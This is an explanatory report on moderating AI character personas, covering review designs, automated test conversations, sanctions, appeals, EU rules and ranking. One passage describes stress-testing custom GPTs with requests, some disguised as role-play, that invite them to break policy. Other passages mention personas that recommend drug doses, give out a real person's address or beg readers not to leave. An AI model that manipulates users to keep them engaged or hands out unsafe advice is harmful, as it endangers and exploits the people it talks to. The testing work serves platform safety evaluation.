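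The platform can't know how many violations it is missing unless people read some of the personas that the software passed. Two or three reviewers could check a random 300 of these a day and would find about four violations. Within a month or so, this would give a reasonable estimate of recall and examples of new tricks or themes that the software does not yet detect.

Human reviewers need checking too. Roblox gives several people the same examples, and if they agree on fewer than 80%, it reconsiders the policy or the training. An 80% threshold is easy to meet when violations are rare, because simple agreement, unlike Cohen's kappa, doesn't correct for agreement by chance.

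Under this design, only creators whose personas look risky have to wait. A classifier like Wei and colleagues', which uses a persona's traits to predict whether it will be less safe, would delay villains far more often than ordinary characters such as stationmasters. Writers of dark fiction might respond by making their public descriptions blander, which would leave readers less informed. Legitimate projects can also be held up because of their subject. In *Our GPT gets randomly published without needing review, and suddenly requires review*, a builder said that OpenAI had rejected a GPT for offering mental health support, although it only directed people to recognised professionals and groups. This is one person's account, but a filter based on topics would make this kind of error.

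### Waiting until a persona has an audience

Most personas get little use. In Lee and Joseph's crawl of Character.AI, 1.6% of personas accounted for over 80% of interactions. If the platform could set an interaction threshold for review that only the top 1.6% ever reached, about 80 of each day's 5,000 new personas would eventually need review.

| Design | Personas reviewed per day | Reviewers | Rule-breaking personas that reach a reviewer, out of 250 |
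|---|---|---|---|
| Everything first | 5,000 | 36 | 250, before publication |
| Readers' reports, assuming 100 a day about different personas, half of them justified | 100 | 1 | 50, after publication |
| Software chooses | 1,150 | 9 | 200, before publication |
| Audience threshold | 80 | 1 | 4, after publication |

The last row assumes that popular personas break rules as often as others. Rodriguez and colleagues found almost no relationship between a GPT's popularity and its compliance, while Wei and colleagues found popular personas somewhat less safe on most platforms. Either way, the four out of 250 would have most of the audience, so counting chats gives a better result than counting personas.

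The design also gives reviewers more time for each persona. Even if they spent an hour on each of the 80 personas, the platform would need only about 12 reviewers. They could read the whole definition and try several conversations, neither of which is possible in three minutes. Roblox similarly plans to watch how older players behave in a new game before opening it to younger ones.

Creators can publish immediately, and most never go through review, which suits hobbyists who want to try something out. Successful creators face review only after users have become attached to the persona, so a rejection is likely to cause more resentment than an early one would. Some creators may also publish several near-identical copies of a persona to keep each below the review threshold. A platform can counter this by adding up the chats of personas with similar text.

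Some content, though, is too harmful to publish even to a tiny audience. A persona that gives out a real woman's address can endanger her after one chat, and personas that sexualise children should never appear at all. A sensible approach would be for the platform to screen every persona automatically for such content and hold suspected cases for human review. All other personas could go public at once, with a thorough review for those that become popular and a report button for the rest. The platform would accept that some lesser violations with tiny audiences stay up indefinitely.

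### Edits, private personas and new models

Approval applies to one version of a persona, but a creator can get a mild version approved and rewrite it the next day. The usual remedy is to review each new version while the old one stays available, which is fairer to creators than taking a persona offline every time they fix a typo. CurseForge reviews a project again with every file its creator uploads. If moderators reject the new file, users can still download the last approved version, according to CurseForge's *Reviewing content*. Meta treated edited AI Studio characters the same way.

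Reviewing every edit can also be expensive. If creators edited each persona twice on average, a full review of every version would take 750 hours a day and about 107 reviewers. Showing reviewers only the changed lines, at 30 seconds an edit, would cut the total to about 333 hours a day and 48 reviewers. But a creator could turn one character into another through a series of small changes, so the software should compare each version with the last one that a person approved.

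OpenAI handles plugin updates differently depending on what changes. Plugins are replacing custom GPTs, which OpenAI plans to retire for most users on 11 December 2026. Personal accounts can no longer create or publish custom GPTs, according to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, which also gives the retirement date. Plugins go through review before they first appear in a public directory. Eligible updates then go live once they pass automated checks, but developers must upload a new package to change a plugin's written instructions or description. A character-chat platform could use automated checks for a new picture or tag and have a person review changes to the greeting or definition.

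Private personas are not usually reviewed. Meta exempted them, and the former volunteer moderator said that moderators had no access to them. Most can reasonably be left alone because only their creators can chat with them, but creators can also use the private setting to avoid the rules. Software could still scan private text for sexualised depictions of children without a person reading the rest. Review should start when a private persona becomes public or its creator shares a link to it.

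A persona's text can stay the same while the model running it changes. In August 2026, Meta added a note to its AI Studio announcement (Meta, 2024) saying that people could no longer create or edit characters, but that existing ones would stay active and move to its latest models. Those characters may now behave differently from the versions that Meta reviewed, and their creators can't adjust them. A platform that changes its model should test its most popular personas again, even if no one has edited them.

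### Test conversations

A reviewer has to talk to a persona to find out how it behaves. Game platforms already do something similar. CurseForge's moderators can play a mod before publication, and Roblox now also monitors play in real time in addition to checking uploads, as Digital Reviews reports.

Rodriguez and colleagues automated such tests for custom GPTs. Their software searched the GPT Store for keywords related to romance, cybersecurity and academic work. A model then read each GPT's title and description and wrote five direct requests inviting the GPT to break a rule, such as asking a study assistant to write an essay. The software sent the requests, and a model judged the answers against a more detailed version of OpenAI's policy. A GPT failed if the model found a violation in even one answer.

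Of 782 GPTs, 58.7% failed the tests. The failure rate was 98.0% for romance, about two-thirds for academic work and 7.4% for cybersecurity. The keyword search found GPTs that were especially likely to fail, and the tests measured what a GPT could be prompted to do, not what its creator intended, so the result does not mean that OpenAI's reviewers got 58.7% of their decisions wrong.

The failures often came from the underlying model rather than the creators' instructions. Rodriguez and colleagues put the same requests to ordinary GPT-4, without any creator's instructions. Of the 382 failing GPTs they could compare, GPT-4 also failed in 348 cases (91%). A platform that rejected every persona failing such a test, without also testing a neutral persona, would mostly be punishing creators for the model's faults.

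Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to testing personas. Writing the requests and judging the answers cost just over one cent per GPT, compared with about $1.25 in wages for a five-minute human check. At that price, testing 5,000 new personas a day would cost around $63, plus the cost of generating their replies.

The accuracy of the judging is a bigger concern. The judge scored 0.975 on F1, but on only 40 answers, all of them to direct requests. When Rodriguez and colleagues disguised requests as role-play or storytelling, human annotators could barely agree on how to judge the answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.126, compared with 0.826 for direct requests. This matters because almost everything on a character-chat platform is role-play. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) also found that estimates of how often chatbots break an organisation's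 policies varied between families of judging models. Software can pick out the most worrying conversations, but a person should therefore read them before the platform acts against a creator.

Five single requests are also too few. Some tests need to be long, because harm can develop slowly, as it did in Liao and colleagues' simulated conversations. There also have to be enough of them to catch occasional failures. If a persona goes wrong in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it happen at least once in n independent tests is:

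Chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a persona goes wrong in 5% of conversations, ten test conversations have a 40% chance of catching the problem, and it takes 59 to reach 95%. If it goes wrong in 0.1% of conversations, reaching 95% takes about 3,000 tests. At that rate, a persona with 200,000 conversations would go wrong about 200 times, so users need a way to report even a persona that has passed every test.

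## Sanctions, explanations and appeals

Once a reviewer confirms that a persona breaks a rule, the platform has to decide what to do about the persona, based on the harm it could cause, and what to do about its creator, based on why they broke the rule. A persona that gives out a stranger's address has to come down at once, even if its creator pasted the address in by accident, but the creator shouldn't be banned for an accident. If only the model's replies break the rule, the platform may still have to withdraw the persona, but it has no reason to punish the creator.

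### Five sanctions

| Sanction | What changes for the creator | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Request to edit | Has a few days to change a particular line | A careless breach that is easy to fix |
| Removal | Loses one persona from the public catalogue | A breach too harmful to leave up, or a request the creator ignored |
| Lower visibility | All their personas drop in search and recommendations for a fixed period | Repeated minor breaches |
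| Loss of publishing rights | Can still chat, but can't publish, either for a time or for good | Repeated serious breaches, or deliberate evasion |
| Ban | Loses the whole account, including private personas | Deliberate and severe harm, such as sexualising children or targeting a real person |

Moderators have to infer a creator's intentions from what the creator did. Someone who disguises a banned word with punctuation, or rewrites a persona the day after it passes review, probably knows the rule, while someone who fixes the offending line within an hour of a warning probably didn't know it. A creator who posts a removed persona again as a new one isn't necessarily defying the moderators. In October 2025, JanitorAI acknowledged that creators who had corrected a removed persona could not republish it and had to make a new one.

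A second breach should count only if it comes after a notice about the first, because a creator who misreads one rule and applies the misreading to 30 personas has made one mistake. Simple strike systems are also unfair to prolific creators. Suppose moderators wrongly remove 1% of harmless personas, and a third removal brings a ban. A blameless creator with 300 personas then has a 58% chance of being wrongly banned, while one with two personas has no chance of it. Letting old strikes expire reduces this risk, and so does having someone read the creator's whole record before a ban.

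Many people make only one or two personas, so the first notice may be the only sanction they ever receive. It can still be severe if they lose a lot of writing. Forbes' *Three Dudes Run The Biggest AI Romantic Fantasy Site For Women* (2026) describes a JanitorAI creator who drafts thousands of words of backstory for characters such as a werewolf roommate. The platform should let creators keep a removed persona's text so that they can revise it, unless the text itself is illegal.

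### What people do after a removal

The best evidence on how people respond to removals comes from Reddit and Facebook. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) studied r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's moderators removed 22,788 comments between January 2015 and March 2018.

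Someone who breaks a rule at the height of a quarrel may calm down even if the comment isn't removed, so simply comparing people's behaviour before and after a removal would be misleading. The researchers used moderators' delays to separate the effect of removal from this calming down. About 40% of removals took more than two hours, and some people kept commenting in the meantime. For each of them, the researchers compared the last comment before the removal with the first one after it, then compared that change with the change in a similar person whose own offending comment was still up at the same point.

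People whose comments were removed broke the rules less often in their next comment, and the matched group showed no similar drop. This held both in the same discussion (1,139 pairs) and in other discussions (775 pairs). But removal did not measurably reduce swearing, make people more persuasive or increase their participation. The study is observational, although its design imitates an experiment. It also leaves out people who quit the forum after a removal, which matters because Srinivasan and colleagues found that users left somewhat more often after losing a comment.

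*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) followed people for longer. It analysed 412 million comments by American adults on Facebook, where software scores each comment for violence and incitement. The software hides comments that score above one threshold, and above a higher threshold it deletes the comment and warns the commenter. Comments just above and just below a threshold are nearly identical, so a sudden difference in what the commenters do next is probably an effect of the sanction. This method, called regression discontinuity, is also observational, but it is closer to an experiment than most observational methods.

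| Change after a deletion | First offenders, 7 days | First offenders, 28 days | Repeat offenders, 7 days | Repeat offenders, 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments written | −4.6 | −2.0 (not significant) | −3.4 (not significant) | −9.8 (not significant) |
| Comments that Facebook later hid or deleted | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.11 | −0.28 |

First offenders just below the deletion threshold wrote an average of 13 comments in the following week, and Facebook hid or deleted an average of 0.23 per person. Compared with this baseline, deletion cut commenting by about a third and rule-breaking by about half. Four weeks later, users whose comments had been deleted were commenting about as much as before but still breaking fewer rules.

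Repeat offenders also lost the right to post for 24 hours. Their results were close to those of first offenders, so the extra penalty can't be shown to have had any further effect, although the groups may differ in other ways. The estimates apply only to comments near the threshold, so they provide little evidence about the most extreme material.

Hiding a comment on Facebook had no significant effect on its author's later behaviour. Authors got a warning when Facebook deleted their comment but not when it hid it, so the warning may have mattered as much as the deletion.

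Two randomised experiments have since tested lower visibility. In *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026), the neighbourhood network Nextdoor filtered offensive content for half of 100,000 users in each trial. The first filter relied on users' reports and cut views of offensive comments by only 12%. The second scored content as soon as it appeared and cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither changed how much people posted or how often they posted something offensive.

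These trials provide less evidence about sanctions than their size suggests, because Grüning and Katsaros randomised the people who might see offensive content, not the people who wrote it. The trials show that seeing less offensive content doesn't make people behave better. The Facebook result is more relevant to creators. It suggests that secretly lowering a persona's visibility will protect readers without teaching its creator anything, so a platform that uses this sanction should tell the creator.

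### Whether explanations help

Many people who are sanctioned don't know what they did wrong. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after one of their posts was removed. Of these, 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, 37% did not understand why it happened and 29% were frustrated. Those who had received an explanation or read the forum's guidelines were more likely to consider the removal fair and to expect to post again.

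Explanations are also associated with better behaviour. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and found that people who received an explanation had lower odds of having a later post removed. Explanations from human moderators were no more effective than those from bots. Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, reports on a more recent study by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu of about 10,000 users in 40 forums. The study found that people broke fewer rules and received more upvotes after a removal, and that both effects were stronger when they got an explanation or guidelines.

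None of these studies assigned explanations at random. Moderators may be more likely to explain decisions to people who seem willing to learn, and forums that give explanations may be better run in other ways, so the explanations may have caused only part of the improvement.

The largest study, *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026), suggests that explanations are least effective after the most serious violations. It examined 11.8 million Reddit moderation notices from 2021 to 2025. People counted as complying if they stopped breaking rules without sharply reducing their posting. The average estimated probability of complying was 0.88 after a formatting error and 0.77 after harmful or illegal content. Long explanations were associated with more resistance, especially from people who had posted harmful content. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a notice can stop these people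 from posting but rarely persuades them to follow the rules.

They also found that people complied more, and withdrew less, after a notice from a bot than after one from a human. Withdrawal was most common when the notice came from a forum's shared moderator account. The difference between bots and humans may come partly from the cases they handle. Over half of the bots' notices dealt with matters such as an account being too new, compared with under a fifth of the humans' notices. The difference remained when the researchers compared similar kinds of breach, but the bots may still have had simpler cases.

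Explanations may influence onlookers too. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023), a quasi-experiment on two large Reddit forums, found that people who saw explanations of why other users' posts were removed went on to post more. If a platform explains a removal only in a private message, other creators can't learn from the explanation.

Persona creators may respond differently from commenters, who spend a minute on a comment and may write another that evening. A creator who has lost a week's work has more reason to fix it, but also more reason to leave in anger. Many creators will not publish again for months and may have forgotten the notice by then, so a platform could show it again when they next open the creation form.

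### An account from inside

The former volunteer moderator who revealed the huge backlog of reports in January 2026 also described how the platform's sanctions worked in practice. The account is anonymous, does not name the platform and gives only one side. The moderator had spent just over a year on the team, often working close to full-time.

Some rules were unwritten. For example, a persona could involve sexual abuse of the reader's character, but the greeting could not contain it, because the reader had to have a chance to refuse. The public guidelines did not mention this, and the moderator believed the platform thought vagueness was legally safer. Moderators had no consistent rule on personas of real people and mainly removed those whose subjects regularly sent copyright notices. The developers told moderators not to explain certain rules to creators.

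Rules also changed without warning. Moderators learned of a ban on sexually explicit images from the public announcement, then spent months enforcing it. Later the developers said publicly that any image was allowed if it passed an automatic filter, which let some explicit images through and blocked others.

Banned creators could no longer publish personas or comment, but they could still log in, chat and create personas for private use. In the table above, this kind of ban is classed as a loss of publishing rights. Removing a persona only made it private, so moderators could no longer see it. The moderator said that children remained on the platform after bans, and that people banned for sexualising children could carry on in private.

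Penalties depended on a creator's status. When creators with verified status broke a rule, moderators had to ask them privately to fix the problem, while other creators were penalised immediately. To ban anyone with more than 666 followers, moderators had to ask the developers, who, according to one moderator, never agreed. Even for content that sexualised minors, moderators had instructions to ban the creator only if the content was "very bad".

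Moderators could not lift bans themselves, so a creator who used the normal appeals process might wait indefinitely, while one who knew a developer got a quick answer. In one dispute, a moderator found about 50 personas based on a video-game villain who, in the game's story, is a former member of a real racist organisation with a history of murder. With the team's agreement, the moderator removed the personas and banned about eight creators whose text included racist or other hateful material. One of the creators complained privately to the developers, who reversed all the bans, including those of people who had never appealed.

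The moderators received death threats, rape threats and threats to publish their personal details. The moderator says these threats came daily. The moderators had to contact verified creators from their personal Discord accounts, which exposed them further. When one popular creator repeatedly threatened the moderators with violence, the developers joined that creator's chat server and politely asked the creator to stop.

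The developers might describe any of these cases differently. For instance, they could reasonably want a second opinion before banning someone with a large following, since a mistake would affect many readers. But if approval never comes, popular creators are exempt from bans. The account is most useful as a list of checks a platform can run on itself, such as whether a ban stops private use, whether moderators can correct their own mistakes, and how often a private message to a developer overturns a decision.

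### Silence about individual cases

The moderator was not allowed to respond when creators publicly complained about a decision. JanitorAI has published a defence of this kind of silence, last updated in October 2025. JanitorAI argues that naming a creator's offence could permanently attach a label such as "child exploitation" to them and invite harassment. Privacy law in many places protects details of people's sex lives, and a mistaken accusation could be defamatory. JanitorAI adds that answering one public complaint would oblige it to answer them all, and that its answers would not convince people who already distrust it.

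The privacy argument is strong, particularly when creators may be teenagers or may write erotica under a pseudonym. A creator who reveals one fact about a case has not agreed to the publication of the rest. But privacy doesn't justify keeping the rules themselves secret. A platform can publish examples with the identifying details changed, along with the number of removals and successful appeals under each rule. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether a platform that doesn't discuss individual cases treats creators consistently.

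On the same page, JanitorAI said it was not satisfied with its own process and listed improvements in progress. These included:

- private messages on the site between moderators and creators
- a way to republish a corrected persona once a moderator approves it
- an appeals process on the site
- faster tools for handling reports, and a way to report user profiles
- better public guidelines, with links to them on the creation form

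JanitorAI's public guidelines, which it was still clarifying in November 2026, are the easiest part to track from outside. Its messages and appeals are harder to confirm because the people who would see them are sanctioned creators.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes much of this a legal duty for platforms that serve users in the EU, wherever the company is based. A platform's terms must explain in clear language what content it restricts and how it enforces those restrictions. The platform must apply the restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. If the platform in the moderator's account serves EU users, its unwritten rules and its exemption for popular creators would be hard to defend.

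When a platform removes a persona, lowers its visibility or suspends its creator, it must generally send the creator a statement of reasons. The statement has to cover:

- what the platform has restricted, where and for how long
- the facts behind the decision, including whether it followed a report
- whether software detected the content or made the decision
- the law or rule the creator broke, and why the content breaks it
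- how the creator can challenge the decision

The creator then has at least six months to complain for free. The platform must reverse the decision if the complaint shows it was wrong, and it can't decide complaints by software alone. A creator who is still dissatisfied can go to court or to a certified dispute settlement body, whose decision does not bind either side. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover of at most €10 million are usually exempt from the complaints rules, but they still have to give reasons for their decisions.

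Recent mistakes show why human supervision matters. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's software has deleted Facebook and Instagram accounts in error and that people can often appeal only to more software. *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the bug may have caused about 8,200 wrongful bans. When one appeal reveals a fault like this, the platform should look for everyone else the fault affected, because many of them will never appeal. It is therefore sometimes right to lift the bans of people who did not complain, provided the platform can say what the error was.

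The Act also requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable period. Platforms must consider the number of offences, their share of everything the user has posted, their seriousness and, where possible, the user's intentions. Considering the share protects a creator with 300 personas from being suspended simply for reaching a fixed number of offences. The duty doesn't cover lawful content that only breaks the platform's own rules, so a platform must decide for itself how many violations to allow a writer of dark fiction. People who keep submitting manifestly unfounded complaints can also temporarily lose access to the complaints system.

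### A model notice and appeal

Suppose a creator publishes Agnes Thorley, a bad-tempered village apothecary in 1893. A reader reports a chat in which Agnes recommended a dose of a modern painkiller, and a moderator finds a likely cause in the definition. The creator might receive this notice:

> We have removed Agnes Thorley from public view in all countries until you change one line, but you can still open and edit her. Her definition includes the line "Recommends real medicines and exact doses for the reader's symptoms." Our rule on professional advice forbids this because a reader who is ill might follow it. A moderator made this decision after a reader's report, without using software to detect the problem or decide the case. You can bring Agnes back by changing the line and pressing "Resubmit", and a moderator will check the change within two days. You can keep her shop, century and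 temper. This is your first notice under this rule. It does not affect your other personas, and it expires in six months. If you think we are wrong, you can appeal free of charge within six months, and a different moderator will read your appeal. You can also go to court or, if you live in the EU, to a certified dispute settlement body.

The notice quotes the offending line so the creator doesn't have to guess, but it gives no details about the reader who complained. An automated account can deliver it to protect the moderator from harassment, and the Reddit studies give no reason to expect a worse response. For a persona that sexualises children, the notice should be much shorter. It should still identify the rule, give the reasons and explain how to appeal, but not suggest a revision.

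In this case, the creator appeals. Agnes lives in 1893, they explain, and "real medicines" meant things like willow bark. A second moderator runs 20 test conversations, and Agnes recommends a dose of a modern drug in nine of them. With that line deleted, she does so in none. The moderator replies:

> We accept that you meant Victorian remedies, and we have deleted the notice from your record. We can't restore the line as it was, because the model often takes it to mean modern drugs. You could write "Talks about old herbal remedies, but never gives doses or treats the reader." If you make that change, Agnes can go public again today.

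The creator gets Agnes back with a clean record, and Agnes no longer gives readers doses. The platform can remove the names and add the case to the examples beside its rule, because other writers of historical fiction are likely to make the same mistake.

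## Ranking, reputation and verified status

Most creators never get a notice from a moderator, but all of them can see which personas are on the front page. Rankings and badges therefore influence many more people than sanctions do, including people who have never broken a rule.

Platforms often mix up popularity, standing and status. Popularity is the attention a persona or creator gets, measured in chats, likes or followers. Standing is a creator's record of keeping the rules. Status is a mark the platform awards, such as a verified badge. Mr Pettifer's creator might have no breaches, nine regular readers and no badge, while the creator of a very popular persona might have several confirmed breaches.

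### What platforms show and reward

Popularity is the easiest of the three to see. Wei and colleagues note that on a typical platform, each persona's page shows how many messages or chats it has drawn. Melting, another character-chat platform, always displays the number of chats. According to Melting's *What are the badges on character cards?*, its badges mark things like adult content and personas available nowhere else, but none shows that a creator follows the rules. Staff also pick "Featured" and "Rising" personas, and Melting's *Creator Feature Update* (2025) added a badge for rising creators.

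Character.AI introduced leaderboards in June 2026. *Character.ai Launches New Tools to Empower AI Content Creators* (Bishop, 2026) reports that "Top Creators" are those whose personas consistently draw engagement, while "Rising Creators" are gaining an audience. A new dashboard shows creators their interactions, followers, likes and most successful personas.

| Platform | Popularity | Standing | Status |
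|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Chats, likes and followers | No part in the leaderboards or dashboard as Bishop describes them | "Top Creators" and "Rising Creators" |
| JanitorAI | Messages and followers | One factor when a creator applies for a badge | Verified badge |
| Melting | Chats | No badge for it | "Featured" and "Rising" |

In *caiMag creator issue 05* (2026), a post for creators, Character.AI promoted its leaderboards as a source of inspiration. This encourages creators to imitate whatever draws chats. The same post announced that followers would be notified when a creator publishes. A popular creator's new persona can now reach a large audience almost immediately, so a platform that reviews personas only after they become popular must review them quickly.

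The way a platform measures popularity also affects which characters it rewards. CharSnap, a small persona site, lets readers sort by "Popular", "Favorites", "New" or "Oldest". In 2024, AI Dungeon ranked trending stories by total actions, counting entries by both players and the AI, so one player with 500 entries counted as much as 50 players with ten each. On a persona site, this ranking would reward characters that keep people talking, whether through a good plot or by begging the reader not to leave. Counting the number of readers instead of messages would weaken that reward.

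Platforms can also give some people's opinions more weight. ArtStation, a site where professional artists show their work, counts likes from prominent artists for more than likes from fans, according to its *How does the Explore Trending Wall work?*. Experienced persona writers might likewise recognise good work that hasn't found an audience yet, but they could also favour their friends.

### Do awards, badges and counters change what people do?

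No published experiment has tested ranking, reputation or verified status on persona creators. The best evidence on amateurs comes from the German-language Wikipedia, whose editors are also unpaid and mostly use pseudonyms. *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards* (Gallus, 2017) tested whether a small award would persuade newcomers to stay.

Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, about 3,000 people made their first edit to an article. Gallus screened out vandals, advertisers and people who had barely contributed, leaving about 370. Of these, 150 chosen at random received the "Edelweiss with Star", a picture posted on their talk page, and had their pseudonyms listed on a public page. The award brought no money or privileges.

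In the following month, 42% of the 1,617 winners in the analysis made at least one edit, compared with 35% of the 2,390 other newcomers. Winners were still more likely to be active in each of the next four quarters. The effect was smaller for edits to articles alone (36% versus 32%), so some of the extra activity was discussion or other work outside articles.

Gallus measured whether people stayed, not whether they did good work. By May 2015, Wikipedia had blocked 33 winners (2%) and 77 of the others (3%), all of whom Gallus left out of the analysis. This hints that the award may encourage people to follow the rules. The gap is small and the experiment was not designed to test it, but it is a reason to try a similar award for creators whose first persona passes review.

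Gallus announced no target, so the winners had not been working towards the Edelweiss. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, does announce targets, such as the 600 votes on questions required for its "Electorate" badge. In *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013) lined up users' records by the day they earned a badge. Voting on questions rose in the weeks before users earned Electorate, then fell almost immediately to near its earlier level. Voting on answers dipped shortly before they earned it, which suggests that users were switching to the kind of vote that counted towards the badge.

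Anderson and colleagues explain this with a model in which users weigh the value of a badge against how much they dislike departing from their preferred activities. As users get closer to the target, they become more willing to change their behaviour because they will have the badge sooner. Once they earn it, the badge gives them no further reason to do so. This suggests that a target should be surprisingly hard to reach, because an easy badge soon stops motivating users.

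Later work found that part of the rise was an illusion. Anyone who earns a voting badge on a particular day must have voted that day, so lining up the records by the day each person earned the badge creates a peak even among people who don't care about badges. Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020), in *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, allowed for this in data on 6,916 people who had earned the Electorate badge. About 20% voted much more to get the badge, while over 40% didn't change their behaviour. Most of those who had voted more almost stopped voting afterwards.

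A badge for publishing ten personas without a breach would probably influence only a minority of creators, and they might become careless once they had it. Making the badge revocable would give them a reason to stay careful.

Counters can also encourage people to do things just to raise the number. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, used to display streak counters showing how many days in a row each person had contributed. It removed them without warning in May 2016. *How Gamification Affects Software Developers* (Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs, 2020) studied 433,138 developers before and after the change. Of the streaks that began in early 2016 and lasted at least 14 days, 4.4% went on to exceed 100 days, compared with 2.0% a year later.

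After the streak counters were removed, the share of days with just one contribution fell from 36% to 32% during streaks of 60 days or more. Some developers had apparently been making token contributions to keep their streaks alive. Weekend work also fell slightly. Everyone lost the counters at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and other changes may explain part of the difference between the two years. But the number of long streaks began to drop right after the removal.

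A persona platform that rewarded daily publishing could encourage creators to submit near-identical personas, which would add to the review queue. It would do better to reward creators for improving personas they have already published.

### The risk in ranking by chats

Wei and colleagues' tests showed that popular personas are somewhat less safe on most platforms, though even the larger gaps are only about five more unsafe answers per 50 questions. But ranking personas by number of chats can magnify a small difference, because those at the top attract more users, whose chats help keep them there. Creators looking for a persona to copy will also see those first.

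The correlation does not show that rankings caused the problem. Villains, for example, may score worse and also be popular because they make good stories. Wei and colleagues also drew their "random" personas from each platform's default listing, so they compared the most popular personas with others that the platform was already showing to visitors. The gap between popular and obscure personas could be larger or smaller than the one they measured.

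No platform changed its ranking during the study, so we can't tell from the results how much harm a different ranking would prevent. Still, a platform has good reason to try one, since moving a persona down a list penalizes its creator much less than removing it.

Wei and colleagues suggest that their classifier, which predicts a persona's safety from its traits, could improve platforms' search and recommendations. This would rank villains lower merely because of their traits, whereas a ranking based on confirmed breaches would depend on what the creator had done.

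### What a verified badge means

JanitorAI's *How can I get verified as a creator?*, updated in July 2026, describes one verification scheme in detail. To apply, creators need at least five public personas and either 10,000 followers or three personas with at least 50,000 messages each. A staff member then considers the originality and quality of their work, whether their audience is genuine, how they engage with the community and whether they follow the rules. An old penalty does not automatically disqualify a creator, because reviewers consider how serious and recent it was and whether it was part of a pattern. Rejected creators can reapply after three months but get no individual feedback.

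These requirements exist partly because such a scheme is hard to run. JanitorAI's staff originally verified creators whose work they happened to notice, which was unfair to those they missed. The platform then opened a request form, received tens of thousands of submissions and had to pause the scheme. Requiring a minimum audience keeps the number of applications manageable.

But it also means that creators must be popular enough to apply before their standing counts. A careful creator with 2,000 followers and modest message counts can't get the badge. Readers could also easily take a blue tick to mean that a persona is safe, whereas JanitorAI means only that the creator is established. The platform says that the badge is not an endorsement, brings no privileges or special treatment from moderators, and can be revoked.

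Roblox uses its verified badge mainly to identify people. According to Roblox's *Introducing the Verified Badge!*, the first recipients included well-known game owners, makers of avatar items, influencers and brands. The badge helps players recognise impersonators. Creators can't apply for it, and Roblox says it has no effect on search or recommendations.

The game publisher Bethesda gives verified creators a much bigger privilege. Its Verified Creator programme, which opened for *Skyrim* in December 2023, lets approved mod makers sell their work through the game's official store. Losing that status costs a creator income, so Bethesda has more power over its verified creators than JanitorAI has over its own. But Bethesda also earns money from their sales, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

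Even a platform that takes no share of creators' sales may hesitate to punish those who bring in readers, as the former volunteer moderator's account of the 666-follower threshold suggests. JanitorAI's stated policy of no special treatment is better. A platform could show that it follows such a policy by publishing how often it penalises large and small creators for the same breach.

If a platform wants a second opinion before it punishes a popular creator, it should set a deadline for that opinion, because a popular creator's breach reaches more readers and sets an example for others. It could allow 24 hours and let the moderator's decision stand if no answer arrives. It should still take content down immediately in urgent cases.

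Taking away a badge can be a useful sanction, because the creator loses prestige while readers keep access to the persona. It works only if the platform checks creators after verifying them. JanitorAI did not ask existing badge holders to reapply under its new process, so some still have badges that staff awarded at their discretion.

### Ranking three personas

A platform can bring standing into its rankings by giving less weight to chats with personas whose creators have broken the rules. One simple formula is:

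Ranking score = chats in the past 30 days × 0.5ᵇ

b is the number of upheld breaches on the creator's record from the past six months, and each one halves the score. A breach is upheld if a moderator has confirmed it and the creator has either lost an appeal or not made one in time. Unconfirmed reports should not count, because rivals could push a persona down the list by reporting it repeatedly.

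Consider three invented personas. Duke Corvin's creator has twice used real private people's names in greetings. The other two creators have clean records.

| Persona | Chats | Upheld breaches | Rank by chats | Discounted score | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke Corvin, a jealous vampire | 90,000 | 2 | 1 | 22,500 | 3 |
| Captain Rook, a murderous smuggler | 60,000 | 0 | 2 | 60,000 | 1 |
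| Nell Ashby, a lighthouse keeper | 40,000 | 0 | 3 | 40,000 | 2 |

Corvin drops from first place to last. Rook moves to the top even though he kills people in his story, because the formula penalises broken rules, not dark themes. Corvin's creator now has a reason to follow the rules, since the persona's score will double each time an old breach expires.

The effect on Rook's creator depends on how likely moderators are to catch a breach. Suppose that breaking a rule would bring Rook 20% more chats, or 72,000. In a ranking by chats alone, this can only help. With the discount, his score falls to 36,000 if moderators uphold a breach. If the chance of that is q, his expected score is:

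72,000 × (1 − q ÷ 2)

This equals his current 60,000 when q is one-third, so Rook's creator gains on average by breaking the rule if moderators catch fewer than a third of such breaches. A platform with a year-long backlog of reports would probably catch far fewer. Cutting scores by 90% instead of 50% would lower the break-even q to about 19%, but a wrong decision would also harm an innocent creator much more.

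As with strikes, prolific creators need some protection. The platform could apply most of the discount to the persona that broke the rule and only a little to the creator's other work. It would then have to watch for creators who delete the persona and publish a copy. In the EU, it would generally also have to send a statement of reasons for the discount.

The formula does nothing about a persona whose text is clean but whose replies are harmful, like the neutral "Boyfriend" persona in Juneja and Lomidze's tests. The platform could use test conversations to find such personas and show them to fewer readers. It should not count the test results against the creator's standing, because the fault may lie with the model.

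### Creators with little to lose

Reputation matters most to creators who already have an audience. The typical creator in Lee and Joseph's crawl had four followers. The typical persona was probably far from the front page, so halving its score would have little effect.

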